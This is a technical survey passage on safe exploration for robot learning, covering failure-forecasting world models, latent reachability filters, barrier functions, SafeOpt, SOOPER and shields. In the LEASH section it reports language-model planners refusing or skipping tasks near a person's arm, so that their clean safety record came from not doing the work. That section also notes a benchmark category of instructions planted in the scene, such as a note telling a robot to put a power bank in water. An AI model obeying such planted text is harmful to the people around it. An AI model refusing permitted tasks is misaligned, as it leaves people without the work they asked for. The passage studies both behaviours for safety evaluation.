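Li and colleagues built a simulated benchmark, FailureBench, from four tasks for a robot arm. The arm has to push a puck without losing it over the edge of the workspace, knock a ball into a goal without sending it out of bounds, push a fragile object around a wall, and push an object past a vase. For the world model, they added noise to the task policy's actions to produce failures and recorded between 20,000 and 200,000 steps containing them.

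Over a million steps of further training, FARL had 43.6% fewer failure episodes on average than the same learning method without protection. It still failed hundreds or thousands of times on each task. The table compares FARL with two variants. One uses the safety critic from Recovery RL instead of the world model's forecast, and the other searches the world model for a safe action instead of using a recovery policy.

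| Task | FARL | Recovery RL critic | Search for safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puck (Bounded Push) | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Ball (Bounded Soccer) | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Fragile object | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The Recovery RL critic led to 92% more failures in Bounded Soccer, where a rolling ball makes it important to look ahead. On the vase task, FARL's results varied so much between runs that its lead could be due to chance.

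The search did worst with the ball, although it used the same world model. Li and colleagues attribute this to the fast motion. Searching is also biased, because it picks the sequence of actions that the model scores highest, and that score may be wrong.

Li and colleagues trained the same starting policy with three constrained algorithms (the penalty method, CPO and a related algorithm), and FARL's final returns were 2.3 to 12 times those of the best of the three. They suggest that these algorithms pull the policy away from what it learned from the demonstrations. The comparison covers only returns, so it doesn't show whether constrained training caused more or fewer failures.

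On a real Franka arm, the researchers ran three similar tasks for 50 episodes each. In one of them, a person kept moving a decorative flower into the robot's way. FARL had 73.1% fewer failures requiring human intervention. This figure counts failing steps, so one long contact can count several times, and the number of interventions may have fallen by a larger or smaller percentage. Preparation took 30 to 60 minutes of remote control per task, including time spent deliberately steering the robot into failures.

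FARL's returns rose by 11.3% on average during this training. The unprotected robot's returns rose by about 15%, but from a lower starting point, and it finished behind FARL on two of the three tasks. So the protection did not stop the robot from improving, but there is little sign that it sped up learning.

### The point of no return

FARL predicts what will happen if the robot keeps following the task policy. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, computes whether the robot could still prevent a failure. It finds every state from which failure is unavoidable, including states where nothing has gone wrong yet.

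The designer first defines a margin l(s), which is negative in failure states and positive elsewhere. The method then computes a value V for every state:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over actions a of V(next state after a) }.

V is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it takes the best available actions. If V is negative, the robot is bound to fail.

Suppose a cart is rolling towards a ledge at 3 metres per step and can slow by 1 metre per step each time. The margin is its distance to the ledge. From 4 metres away, full braking carries the cart forward by 2 metres and then by 1, so it stops with 1 metre to spare and V is 1. If it keeps its speed for one more step, it will be 1 metre from the ledge and still moving at 3 metres per step. Full braking then takes it 2 metres past the edge, so V is −2. The cart is still on solid ground when it starts braking, but no action can keep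 it from going over the ledge.

A safety filter changes a proposed action, usually as little as possible, to keep the system safe. Using V, the filter can let the cart do anything until the next state would have a V near or below zero, and then brake. The supercritical turbine states that Hans and colleagues described have a negative V.

The exact calculation uses a grid of states, which quickly becomes too large as more numbers are needed to describe each state. With 100 values for each number, a car described by two coordinates and a heading needs a million grid points, and an arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, needs 10²⁸. The designer also has to write the physics and the margin as formulas, which is practical for a cart near a ledge but not for a robot lifting an open bag of sweets.

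### Reachability from camera images

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces the hand-written parts with learned ones. A world model, trained on recordings of the robot, compresses camera images into latent states and predicts how actions change them. A classifier, trained on images labelled as failures or not, supplies the margin. Reinforcement learning then runs inside the world model, without further contact with the real world, to approximate V and find the best evasive action for each state.

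While the robot is working, the filter predicts the latent state one step after each proposed action. If V at that state is above a small threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the evasive policy takes over.

In the first test, a simulated car had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. The filter that received only images and the car's heading kept the car safe in 240 of 250 starting states from which a perfect driver could still escape. A learned filter given the exact position and physics kept it safe in 246.

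In the second, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so an ordinary collision check would have been useless. In one recorded failure, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with SQRL, the safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues, which was trained in the same world model. They ran each method 50 times.

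| Method | Lifted safely | Red block fell | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The gap between 20% and 28% is only four runs. It is less informative than the effect of halving SQRL's threshold, which made three more runs safe but nearly stopped the robot from working.

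The third test used a real Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles. The recordings consisted of 1,000 runs with random actions, 150 careful lifts and 150 lifts that spilled sweets. One task policy had learned to lift the bag by its closed end from demonstrations in which the researchers had secretly sealed the opening. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

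It also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills with bags of M&Ms, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the M&Ms bags as bags, but that the world model had no data on how they bend.

### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show how such an error arises. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had never entered a forbidden area. When they used the model to predict a drive into the area, the predicted car vanished from it and reappeared somewhere safe.

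Reachability is especially vulnerable to this kind of mistake because V depends on the best available action. If the model wrongly predicts that even one action avoids failure, a state where failure is unavoidable will look safe.

The UNISafe system counts unfamiliar predictions as failures. An ensemble of five small networks (ten for the car) predicts the next latent state, and the program measures their disagreement (epistemic uncertainty) separately from any randomness they all predict (aleatoric uncertainty). If the disagreement passes a limit, the margin becomes negative, as it would for a collision. Well before the robot reaches an unfamiliar state, the reachability calculation steers it away from the states that lead there.

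Seo and colleagues set the limit using conformal prediction, which derives a threshold from held-out data. For a block-stacking task, they took 100 runs that the networks had not trained on and found, for each run, the level that 95% of its disagreement scores stayed below. They set the limit at the 96th lowest of those 100 levels. About 95% of new runs of the same kind should then stay mostly under the limit. This restricts false alarms on familiar runs, but it doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar runs will exceed the limit.

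The task was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table shows results from 1,000 simulated starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with both kinds of uncertainty mixed | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

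Mixing the two kinds of uncertainty led to slightly fewer failures, but the robot often didn't finish. When the researchers changed the blocks' size, weight and friction, the ordinary latent filter hardly helped. Its failure rate was 49%, compared with 52% for no filter and 22% for UNISafe.

A test of UNISafe on a real Jenga tower replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the ordinary latent filter. The replayed actions did not respond to the tower's state, so these rates may not carry over to a policy that does.

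The uncertainty check helps more when there is less data. In a test with the simulated car, the world model learned from 1,000 safe expert runs plus a varying number of random ones. With no random runs, the ordinary filter distinguished safe states from unsafe ones no better than chance, while UNISafe's balanced accuracy was 84%. With 500 random runs, both reached 97%. An agent that explores carefully produces mostly safe runs, so the check is most useful early in learning.

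If even the evasive action leads to an unfamiliar prediction, UNISafe halts the robot and waits for a person. Halting is sensible in front of a Jenga tower, but a walking robot may fall if it stops mid-stride.

Neither filter is guaranteed to prevent failure, because the world model, the classifier and V are all learned and can be wrong. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, still regards latent filters as indispensable for tasks whose physics nobody can write down.

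### LEASH: a general AI model as the judge

A latent filter learns about spills only from recordings of spills, which someone has to make. General AI models trained on huge amounts of text and images have already learned that water can damage phones. They can also control robots directly, choosing movements based on camera images. Like RAX, agents built this way keep the model's parameters fixed, with no training by trial and error on the robot.

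Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, tested how safely they do this. Their benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 for a real arm, in five groups:

- requests that are unsafe in themselves, such as putting a phone in a bowl of water;
- safe requests with a hazard on the way, such as a laptop between a cup and its coaster;
- sudden events, such as a cat jumping into the basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell;
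- instructions planted in the scene, such as a note that tells the robot to put a power bank in water;
- hazards that the robot has to remember, such as a pan that has just been on the heat.

A path planner that only avoids collisions would allow the phone to go into the water.

The system, LEASH, adds 13 written safety rules and three gates to the planner, the model that controls the robot. The task gate checks the request before planning starts. The action gate checks each movement before it begins. The commit gate checks steps that may be irreversible, currently opening the gripper and pouring, just before they happen. This last check is needed because a release that was safe when a long movement began may be dangerous by the end, for instance if a hand has moved into the basket.

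Each gate sends the camera images, the rules and the proposal to a fast model called Jev, which returns a safety score between 0 and 1. The score must be above 0.5 for tasks and actions but only above 0.3 for irreversible steps, though a higher threshold might seem natural there. Only the task gate can end a task. If either of the other gates refuses, the planner has to find another way or give up.

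People reviewed every run and counted it as harmful if it caused damage or probably would have without intervention, as when the robot carried a knife over someone's hand. In the table, the arrows point from the result without LEASH to the result with it. The real-robot columns show counts out of 13 runs.

| Planner | Harm, simulated | Safe success, simulated | Harmful runs, real | Safe successes, real |
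|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 79.0% → 80.8% | 2 → 0 | 9 → 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 72.1% → 78.6% | 5 → 0 | 6 → 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 75.0% → 79.7% | 2 → 0 | 8 → 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not run | not run | 3 → 0 | 7 → 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | 23.2% → 51.1% | not run | not run |
| Grok 4.7 | not run | not run | 10 → 5 | 3 → 7 |

Harm fell for every planner, and the rate of safe success rose. But a correct refusal counts as a success, so the safe success rate can rise without the robot completing more work. GPT-6 Astra refused more of the unsafe requests with LEASH, while its safe successes on the memory tasks fell from 67% to 49%. Thirteen runs without harm is also a small sample, because if the true rate of harm were 20%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 13 runs.

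It is hard to tell how much the gates contributed, because the planners without LEASH had neither gates nor rules, and Zhu and colleagues did not test the rules alone. In simulation, the task gate stopped only about half of the unsafe requests, and the two stronger GPT planners, which had read the rules, refused the rest. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from telling the planner what to avoid.

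For those two planners, more than 99.9% of the actions and irreversible steps that the gates approved were safe. But these planners rarely proposed anything harmful, so a gate that approved everything might have scored nearly as well. With GPT-6 Luna as the planner, the action gate let through at least 25 unsafe actions.

Some of the harm came from collisions unrelated to the meaning of the scene. In physical trials, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 hit the table, and Grok 4.7 also hit the wrist camera. A judge given a picture and a proposed movement would struggle to predict such errors because they depend on how the arm moves. Reachability analysis is better suited to predicting them, so it could be useful to combine the two checks.

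Each check takes 1.5 to 2 seconds. LEASH added less than 2% to the total time for agents that spend about four minutes on a task. The checks would be too slow for a policy that makes ten decisions a second, though such a policy could still use the task gate.

The simulation results were misleading about how the planners would behave near people. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra moved a blade or another hazardous object safely around a person's arm in 16 of 18 runs. On the real robot, with a mannequin's arm on the table, every planner except Grok 4.7 declined to start when it ran without LEASH. When the researchers replaced the arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models started immediately. With LEASH, the four best planners each failed the same two of 13 tasks, both of which involved a knife near a hand, so their clean safety record near people came from not doing the tasks.

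### When the model is confidently wrong

UNISafe gives no warning if its networks all make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026) demonstrated this with a simulated car in *When World Models Lie*. They trained the world model on 1,500 runs on ordinary ground and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks had all learned the old speed, so their disagreement stayed low throughout the zone. UNISafe and two other latent filters reacted too late, and the car crashed.

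Cao and Bansal's filter measures the error directly. At each step, it compares the latent state the model predicted with the one the encoder derives from the new camera image. Recent errors set the radius of a region around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest V in that region. If the predicted state has a V of 0.4 but the region includes a state with a V of −0.2, the filter intervenes. In the slippery zone, the errors grew, so the region expanded and the car steered away in time.

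The filter can detect a problem only after the car starts to slip. That is soon enough if the car is still some distance from the obstacle, but too late if the first sign of a wrong prediction is the accident itself, as when a robot lets go of a glass.

Cao and Bansal also prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. The proof assumes that the new run resembles the runs used for calibration, which isn't true of a car on its first slippery patch. A small error could also cause a crash, so the limit does not cap the number of accidents.

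A stricter threshold cannot make up for missing information. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter set to allow few failures will also block safe actions. Suppose a stiff bag and a soft one produce the same latent state, and a quick lift spills only the stiff one. The filter has to allow the lift for both or block it for both until the robot measures something that tells them apart, such as the force needed to bend the bag.

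## Exploration with safety guarantees

Latent safety filters come without a guarantee, but some other methods offer one. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares the prior knowledge that different methods require with the guarantees they provide. Model-free reinforcement learning requires little more than a reward and a description of the states and actions, and the tutorial lists its guarantees as "none intrinsic". Methods with stronger guarantees require more prior knowledge, such as a bound on the model's errors or on how abruptly the physics can change.

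Every safety proof shows that an action is safe under certain assumptions, so its value depends on whether those assumptions are true of the robot.

### Growing a safe set

Take a delivery robot that has to learn how fast it can drive round a bend. Its margin is 1 when it stands still and 0 when a wheel lifts off the ground. At 1.0 metre a second, the margin is guaranteed to be at least 0.6. The designers also know that the margin can shrink by at most 2 for each extra metre a second. It therefore cannot fall below zero before the speed reaches

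1.0 + 0.6 / 2 = 1.3 metres a second.

The robot can try 1.3 although it has never driven that fast. If the margin there is at least 0.3, the safe set grows to 1.45. The steps get shorter as the margin shrinks, so the robot approaches the tipping speed without passing it. The figure of 2 is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how quickly one quantity can change with another.

Real measurements are noisy, so one good reading guarantees nothing. The usual remedy is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that expects similar inputs to give similar results. For every speed it gives a mean prediction and a standard deviation, which is small near the speeds already tried and larger further away. The pessimistic bound is

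lower bound = mean − β × standard deviation,

where β sets the level of caution. A mean of 0.7, a standard deviation of 0.05 and a β of 2 give a lower bound of 0.6.

Sui and colleagues built an algorithm called SafeOpt on this idea in 2015. As *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains, SafeOpt tries only points in the current safe set. It narrows these to the points that might be the best or might enlarge the set, then picks the one with the widest gap between its upper and lower bounds.

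Roboticists took up the method for tuning controllers. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) adapted it to small drones, counting a setting as safe if flight performance was very likely to stay above a minimum. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) allowed several safety conditions at once. This kind of tuning can handle only a few settings, which stay fixed throughout each trial run, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent has to choose a new action at every step.

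### From settings to single actions

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to single actions. They counted a state as safe if the policy could still return the system to its target from there, for instance by bringing a tilted pendulum upright.

Their proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step from any state in a region lowers this quantity, the system stays in that region and ends up at the target.

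The agent has no exact model of how the system moves, so it uses a Gaussian process to predict the next state with an error margin. Suppose the function is now at 5.0 and its predicted value at the next step is 4.6. With an error margin of 0.3, the worst case is 4.9, which is still a fall, so the state passes, but a margin of 0.6 raises the worst case to 5.2 and the state fails. The program checks only a grid of states, so it requires a slightly larger fall at each one to account for the states in between.

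The agent explores by choosing the state and action it is most uncertain about, among those whose worst predicted next state is still inside the safe region. The new measurement shrinks the error margins, so the safe region expands to include more states.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it back up once it tilted past a certain angle. The agent started with a model that set the pendulum's mass too low and left out friction. After 50 measurements, the safe region was larger, the controller performed much better, and the pendulum had never fallen. But the grid restricts the method to small problems like this one, where the state is only an angle and a speed. Exact reachability analysis has the same limitation. The later paper *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* adds that the method relies on someone resetting the system at each step.

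### SOOPER: keeping count of a safety budget

SOOPER, the algorithm in that later paper, does not use the grid. It starts from a cautious prior policy that performs poorly but is assumed to be safe. This policy can come from a simulator or from old recordings.

SOOPER gives each run a cost budget d. Before each action, it adds the cost already incurred to a pessimistic forecast of what will follow if the agent takes the action and then hands over to the prior policy:

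cost so far + pessimistic future cost < d.

Later costs are discounted. If the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4, it may take an action with a forecast cost of 5, but if the forecast is 7, the prior policy takes over. SOOPER makes the forecast pessimistic by adding a penalty wherever its world model is uncertain.

The agent practises in the world model between real runs. A practice run ends where the prior policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have collected from there. It therefore learns to avoid handovers whenever it can do better by itself. Without this rule, the agent still accumulated high costs on two simulated tasks.

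The paper proves that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every round of learning. It also proves that the agent's average shortfall against the best safe policy shrinks towards zero. The proofs assume that

- the prior policy is safe under every model that fits the initial knowledge;
- random disturbances follow a bell curve;
- the physics, rewards and costs have known Lipschitz constants;
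- the model's error margins are correct.

The guarantee still limits only an average cost, and the researchers list stricter limits, on the chance of entering particular states, as future work.

On hardware, SOOPER trained a remote-controlled racing car, which made 60 decisions a second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. Hitting a tyre incurred a safety cost that rose with speed, and leaving the arena also incurred a cost. The prior policy came from a simple simulator. Over five repetitions, the car's average reward roughly doubled, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. A prior policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving also worked.

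The practical version estimates its uncertainty from an ensemble of neural networks, with no proof that its error margins are correct. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to this version, though the car's good record is evidence that the method works.

### Safe Stochastic Explorer: allowing for slips

A robot on sand may aim for one spot and slide to another. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, point out that earlier methods for growing a safe set mostly ignored this. On a grid, their method adds a square to the safe set only if it passes three tests:

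- the pessimistic estimate of its danger is below the limit;
- the robot can get back from it to the previous safe set without entering a dangerous square, however it slips;
- every square where the robot might land on the way there passes the first two tests.

The method assumes that the robot's position and its probabilities of slipping are known, that the robot starts in an area where a safe action is always available, and that there is a known limit on how abruptly the danger can change. Under these assumptions, the robot stays safe with high probability and never gets stranded.

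That guarantee applies to grids. For open ground, Shinde and colleagues dropped the second test because it takes too much computation, so the robot can get stuck. They also tried a version that lowers β by 1% whenever the robot runs out of places to go, down to a minimum of 1.45.

A third version lets a robot arm push containers of unknown weight and balance. It treats the unpredictable contact as a kind of slipping. The safety limit is a tilt of about 18 degrees. The table gives the simulation results, rounded to whole percentages. The comparison method assumes that every move goes as planned.

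| Test and method | Reached the goal | Broke the limit | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, slips ignored | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| Grid, slips included | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Open ground, slips ignored | 42% | 50% | 8% |
| Open ground, slips included | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Open ground, slips included, β lowered | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Containers, slips ignored | 36% | 51% | 13% |
| Containers, less slipping assumed | 82% | 4% | 15% |
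| Containers, more slipping assumed | 76% | 0% | 24% |

On the grid, the robot broke no limits in 80 runs, even though its moves went as intended only 35% of the time. On open ground, it broke a limit in 7% of runs, which Shinde and colleagues attribute mainly to Gaussian-process settings that were poorly suited to the terrain.

In the hardware test, a Franka arm with a spatula had to cross a table blocked by Pringles cans, which held different amounts of rock and foam. In both an easy and a hard layout, the arm found cans it could push aside and reached the far side without tipping any too far. The comparison robot drove straight for the goal and knocked cans over. Because it ignored safety, beating it is little evidence of how the method compares with other careful ones. Two layouts are also too few to estimate a failure rate.

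### Control barrier functions

Methods that grow a safe set spend much of their effort finding out where the danger is. If the designers already know that, they can use a control barrier function. This is a formula h(x) that is zero or positive when the state x is safe and negative when it isn't. The filter allows an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number chosen by the designers. The closer the system is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach.

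For a robot near a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. At 0.5 metres with α = 2 per second, the robot can approach the wall at no more than 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 metre per second. If the policy proposes approaching at 1.5 metres per second, the filter reduces the speed to 1.0. At 0.25 metres, the limit is 0.5 metres per second. Because the limit falls in proportion to the distance, the robot can keep getting closer to the wall but never touches it.

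The filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition. If the robot is also moving sideways at 0.8 metres a second, it keeps that speed, because sideways motion doesn't bring it closer to the wall. With a single condition, there is an exact formula for the corrected velocity:

safe velocity = proposed velocity + (shortfall / |∇h|²) × ∇h.

Here ∇h points in the direction in which h grows fastest, and the shortfall is the amount by which the proposal misses the condition. At the wall, ∇h points straight back into the room and has length 1. The proposal misses by 0.5, so the filter adds 0.5 metres a second away from the wall.

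This example assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. A robot that brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared needs 0.63 metres to stop from 1.0 metre a second, so with 0.5 metres left it would hit the wall. The barrier has to include the stopping distance:

h = distance − speed² / (2 × braking rate).

That version requires the robot to be moving slower than 0.9 metres a second by the time it is half a metre away. Such a formula is much harder to find for robots with many joints, although reachability analysis can sometimes compute one.

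The filter also has to act often. If it acted only once a second, the robot could travel at 1.0 metre a second for a full second and end up half a metre past the wall's surface. With a correction every 0.005 seconds, the distance to the wall shrinks by at most 1% per step.

### CBF-RL: training with the filter and removing it

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, used a barrier-function filter to train a policy that could later work without it. They wanted to remove the filter because a walking robot has limited computing power on board and its estimates of its own position are noisy.

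During training in a simulator, the filter corrects every unsafe action the agent proposes. The agent also loses reward for each proposal that breaks the barrier condition, and the penalty grows with the proposal's distance from the corrected action. Yang and colleagues prove that the simple formula remains nearly exact when the simulator uses small time steps, and that the error approaches zero as the steps shrink.

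The experiments tested both parts on a simulated agent that had to cross a flat area with obstacles. The table shows how often the agent reached the goal in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not run | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not run | 51.4% |

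An agent trained with a safety filter, but with no penalty for actions the filter corrected, did worse once the filter was removed than an agent trained without one. The filter had corrected the agent's mistakes, so the agent had no incentive to stop making them. This is a reason to keep the filter after training a robot, or to penalise proposals that need correcting during training.

Training with both the filter and the penalty improved the final result by less than one percentage point over the penalty alone, though the gap grew to four points when the agent's movements were randomly disturbed. The filter helped more clearly during training, when it prevented violations and the agent learned faster.

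Yang and colleagues then trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and ran them on the real robot with no filter. When an operator steered it toward an obstacle, the robot slowed or changed direction to avoid it. It also climbed stairs indoors and outdoors without seeing them, estimating their height and depth from its joint readings. On steps 30 centimetres high, the robot caught its foot and stumbled when using a policy trained without the barrier, but got up and down with the CBF-RL policy.

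These are demonstrations without success rates. All the exploration took place in simulation, so the filter protected a simulated robot. Once the filter is off, the proof no longer applies, and the real robot relies on behavior learned in training. In simulation, removing the filter cut the success rate from 99.0% to 92.7%, which suggests how much is lost by running without it.

### Backup plans and shields

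A predictive safety filter checks whether the system could still be brought to safety after a proposed action. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes a version that, before each step, simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed number of steps under a backup policy. If the simulation ends in a state known to be safe, such as a car at a standstill, the agent may act. Otherwise the backup policy acts. Every accepted action therefore has a recovery plan that worked in simulation, and the designer doesn't have to write a barrier formula or map the whole safe set in advance. Learned filters can also intervene before the danger is immediate. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a person tried to race a real car round an oval track while a learned filter corrected the controls. The filter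 slowed the car before a bend, added up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees) of steering near the edge, and kept the car on the track.

A shield applies the same principle to problems with separate states and actions, such as a robot moving between rooms. The designers write a rule in formal logic, such as "never enter the lift while the doors are closing", and a program works out which actions are allowed in each state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as this list of allowed actions. The shield does not change a choice that is on the list. When outcomes are random, the rule has to hold with some minimum probability, such as 99%, and checking this requires knowing the probability of each outcome. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that few people in reinforcement learning use shields, mainly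 because convenient software is lacking, and supplies a library that connects shields to standard training tools.

### Where the numbers in the proof come from

The delivery robot's safe speed and the robot's distance from the wall both depend on numbers that somebody supplied. If the delivery robot's margin can actually shrink by 4 for each extra metre per second, the safe limit is 1.15 metres per second, and the trial certified as safe at 1.3 could tip it over.

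In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) found that SafeOpt's safety proof does not cover the way the algorithm is usually implemented. The proof requires a particular value of β, which is hard to calculate and often very large. As far as they knew, every earlier implementation had used a rule of thumb instead, usually setting β to 2. As a result, they write, "all theoretical safety guarantees are lost". In their simulations, the true values fell outside SafeOpt's confidence bounds.

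A β of 2 sounds cautious because, if the model is right, the true value lies below the lower bound only about 2.3% of the time. But that is the figure for one point. If an agent relies on 50 such bounds and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.977⁵⁰ = 69%.

Errors at neighbouring points are correlated, so the real figure will usually be lower, but it can still be far above 2.3%. Berkenkamp and colleagues also used a β of 2 for their pendulum and acknowledged that the bound then holds for each state separately, not for all states together.

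Fiedler and colleagues showed that a version of SafeOpt with a properly calculated β works well and stays safe. But calculating β requires a limit on the unknown function's "norm", a measure of how complicated the function is. They argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive this limit from what they know about a machine. When the researchers supplied a wrong limit, the algorithm violated safety significantly. SOOPER and Safe Stochastic Explorer both assume that such a limit is known.

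Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO, which uses the Gaussian process only to choose informative actions to try. Its safety depends on two numbers, the largest possible measurement error and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly the safety margin can change with speed. If the delivery robot measures a margin of 0.7 at 1 metre a second and the error is at most 0.1, the true margin is at least 0.6. With a Lipschitz constant of 2, the robot may then go up to 1.3 metres a second. The researchers argue that engineers can get this constant from physics or a detailed simulation.

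*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that this is no easier, since the constant is also unknown and about as hard to estimate as the norm. It proposes estimating the norm from the data, deliberately on the high side, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability.

Measurements alone cannot show how narrow a dangerous range might be, so some of that knowledge has to come from elsewhere. Suppose the delivery robot shakes violently between 1.21 and 1.24 metres a second. Measurements at 1.2 and 1.25 would show nothing unusual, and any method that relied on them would eventually try 1.22. A Lipschitz constant seems the better form for the outside knowledge, because an engineer who knows the robot's weight and suspension can argue about whether a value of 2 is plausible. It does not help with sudden changes, such as a gripper losing its hold,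 where no finite constant is correct.

Shields have a similar problem. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) write that shielding methods typically assume known probabilities for safety-relevant events, a requirement "seldom met in practice". Their shield uses a range for each probability and plans for the worst value in it. If a robot's chance of falling down a stairwell must stay below 1%, and its data put the risk of one route between 0.5% and 2%, the shield blocks that route until further data bring the top of the range below 1%. In their experiments, the shield remained safe, and the agent's returns recovered as the number of samples grew. However, the agent cannot gather those samples on a route the shield has blocked. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, whose method updates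 the shield while the agent explores, reports that this forces a trade-off between safety and exploration.

Defenders can also point to experiments in which the system stayed safe even though an assumption failed. SOOPER's proof covers normally distributed disturbances added to the robot's motion. The researchers instead disturbed the robot's commands by up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, and safety costs stayed within the limit on all the simulated tasks they tried. They attribute this to a sufficiently cautious prior policy. Extra caution can make up for a moderate error in the assumptions, but the theorem doesn't establish how large that error can be.

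### A safe start and a complete list of hazards

All these methods for real-world exploration must start from a safe speed, region or policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that a rough model is usually accurate near the target, so standard engineering methods can produce a controller that works in a small area. SOOPER showed that the starting policy need not be good. The agent stayed within its limit and reached near-optimal results from each of three starting policies, which differed in caution and performance.

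That makes the requirement easier to meet, but someone still has to establish that the first policy is safe. This is simple for a slow toy car in an arena, but a humanoid on a staircase has no obvious safe state to start from, because it can fall even while standing still.

The proof also covers only the hazards that the designers have written down. A barrier based on the distance to the wall does not stop the robot from carrying a full cup too fast. Shinde and colleagues measured how far each can tipped when the arm touched it, but they assumed that cans knocking into each other would have little effect. One can could therefore push another over without violating the guarantee.

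Designers can add safety conditions as they think of them, as *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* does for controller settings. Each condition needs its own measurements and assumptions, and shrinks the safe set. When Shinde and colleagues combined the safe sets for several containers, they lost the guarantee that the robot could always find its way back. LEASH uses a language model to judge hazards from general knowledge. This can catch dangers that nobody has written down, but it doesn't provide a proof of safety.

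### Getting stuck

A robot that moves only to places it can certify as safe may never leave the area where it started. Suppose a machine runs smoothly below 1,000 revolutions a minute and above 1,400, but vibrates until it breaks at speeds in between. An algorithm like SafeOpt that starts at 800 will never reach 1,500, even if that is the best speed. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) therefore defines the goal as finding the best point within the largest safe set reachable from the start.

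In that example, staying put is correct. More often, the agent stops because its assumptions are too cautious. If the delivery robot's designers set the Lipschitz constant at 12 instead of 2 to be cautious, its first step raises its speed from 1.0 metre a second to 1.05 instead of 1.3. If its measurements are noisy, it may then be unable to certify any further step as safe.

Backup policies can cause the same problem. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) criticises such filters for evaluating the main policy only through the backup manoeuvre. If a robot has to cross a road and the filter's only backup is to stop, the filter will keep the robot on the kerb even when the road is clear and walking straight across would be safe, because stopping in the middle is dangerous. Adding a second backup, such as continuing to the far side, would solve this, but the designer has to anticipate the need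 for it.

One option is to loosen the bounds when progress stops. In Safe Stochastic Explorer's tests on open ground, lowering β cut the share of runs that ended with neither success nor violation from 23% to 2%, but violations rose from 7% to 10%. Shinde and colleagues suggest reporting the change in β to a user, who can decide whether finishing the task is worth the risk. This is reasonable for a robot pushing cans, but the loosened bound no longer provides the original guarantee.

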